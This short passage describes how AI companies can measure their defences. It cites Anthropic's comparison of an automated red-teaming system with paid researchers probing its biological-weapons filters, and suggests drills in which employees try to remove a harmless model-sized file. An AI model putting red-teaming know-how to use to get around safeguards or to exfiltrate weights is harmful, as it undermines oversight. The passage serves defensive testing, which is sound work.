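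Companies can measure how well their defences work. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system, which looks for ways around safeguards, with outside researchers paid to find flaws in its biological-weapons filters. The system equalled or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days, while the researchers had weeks or months. A laboratory could test its defences against insiders in a similar way by asking trusted employees to try to remove a harmless file the size of its model. This would give its threat model measured figures for how many attempts succeeded and how long the others took to detect.
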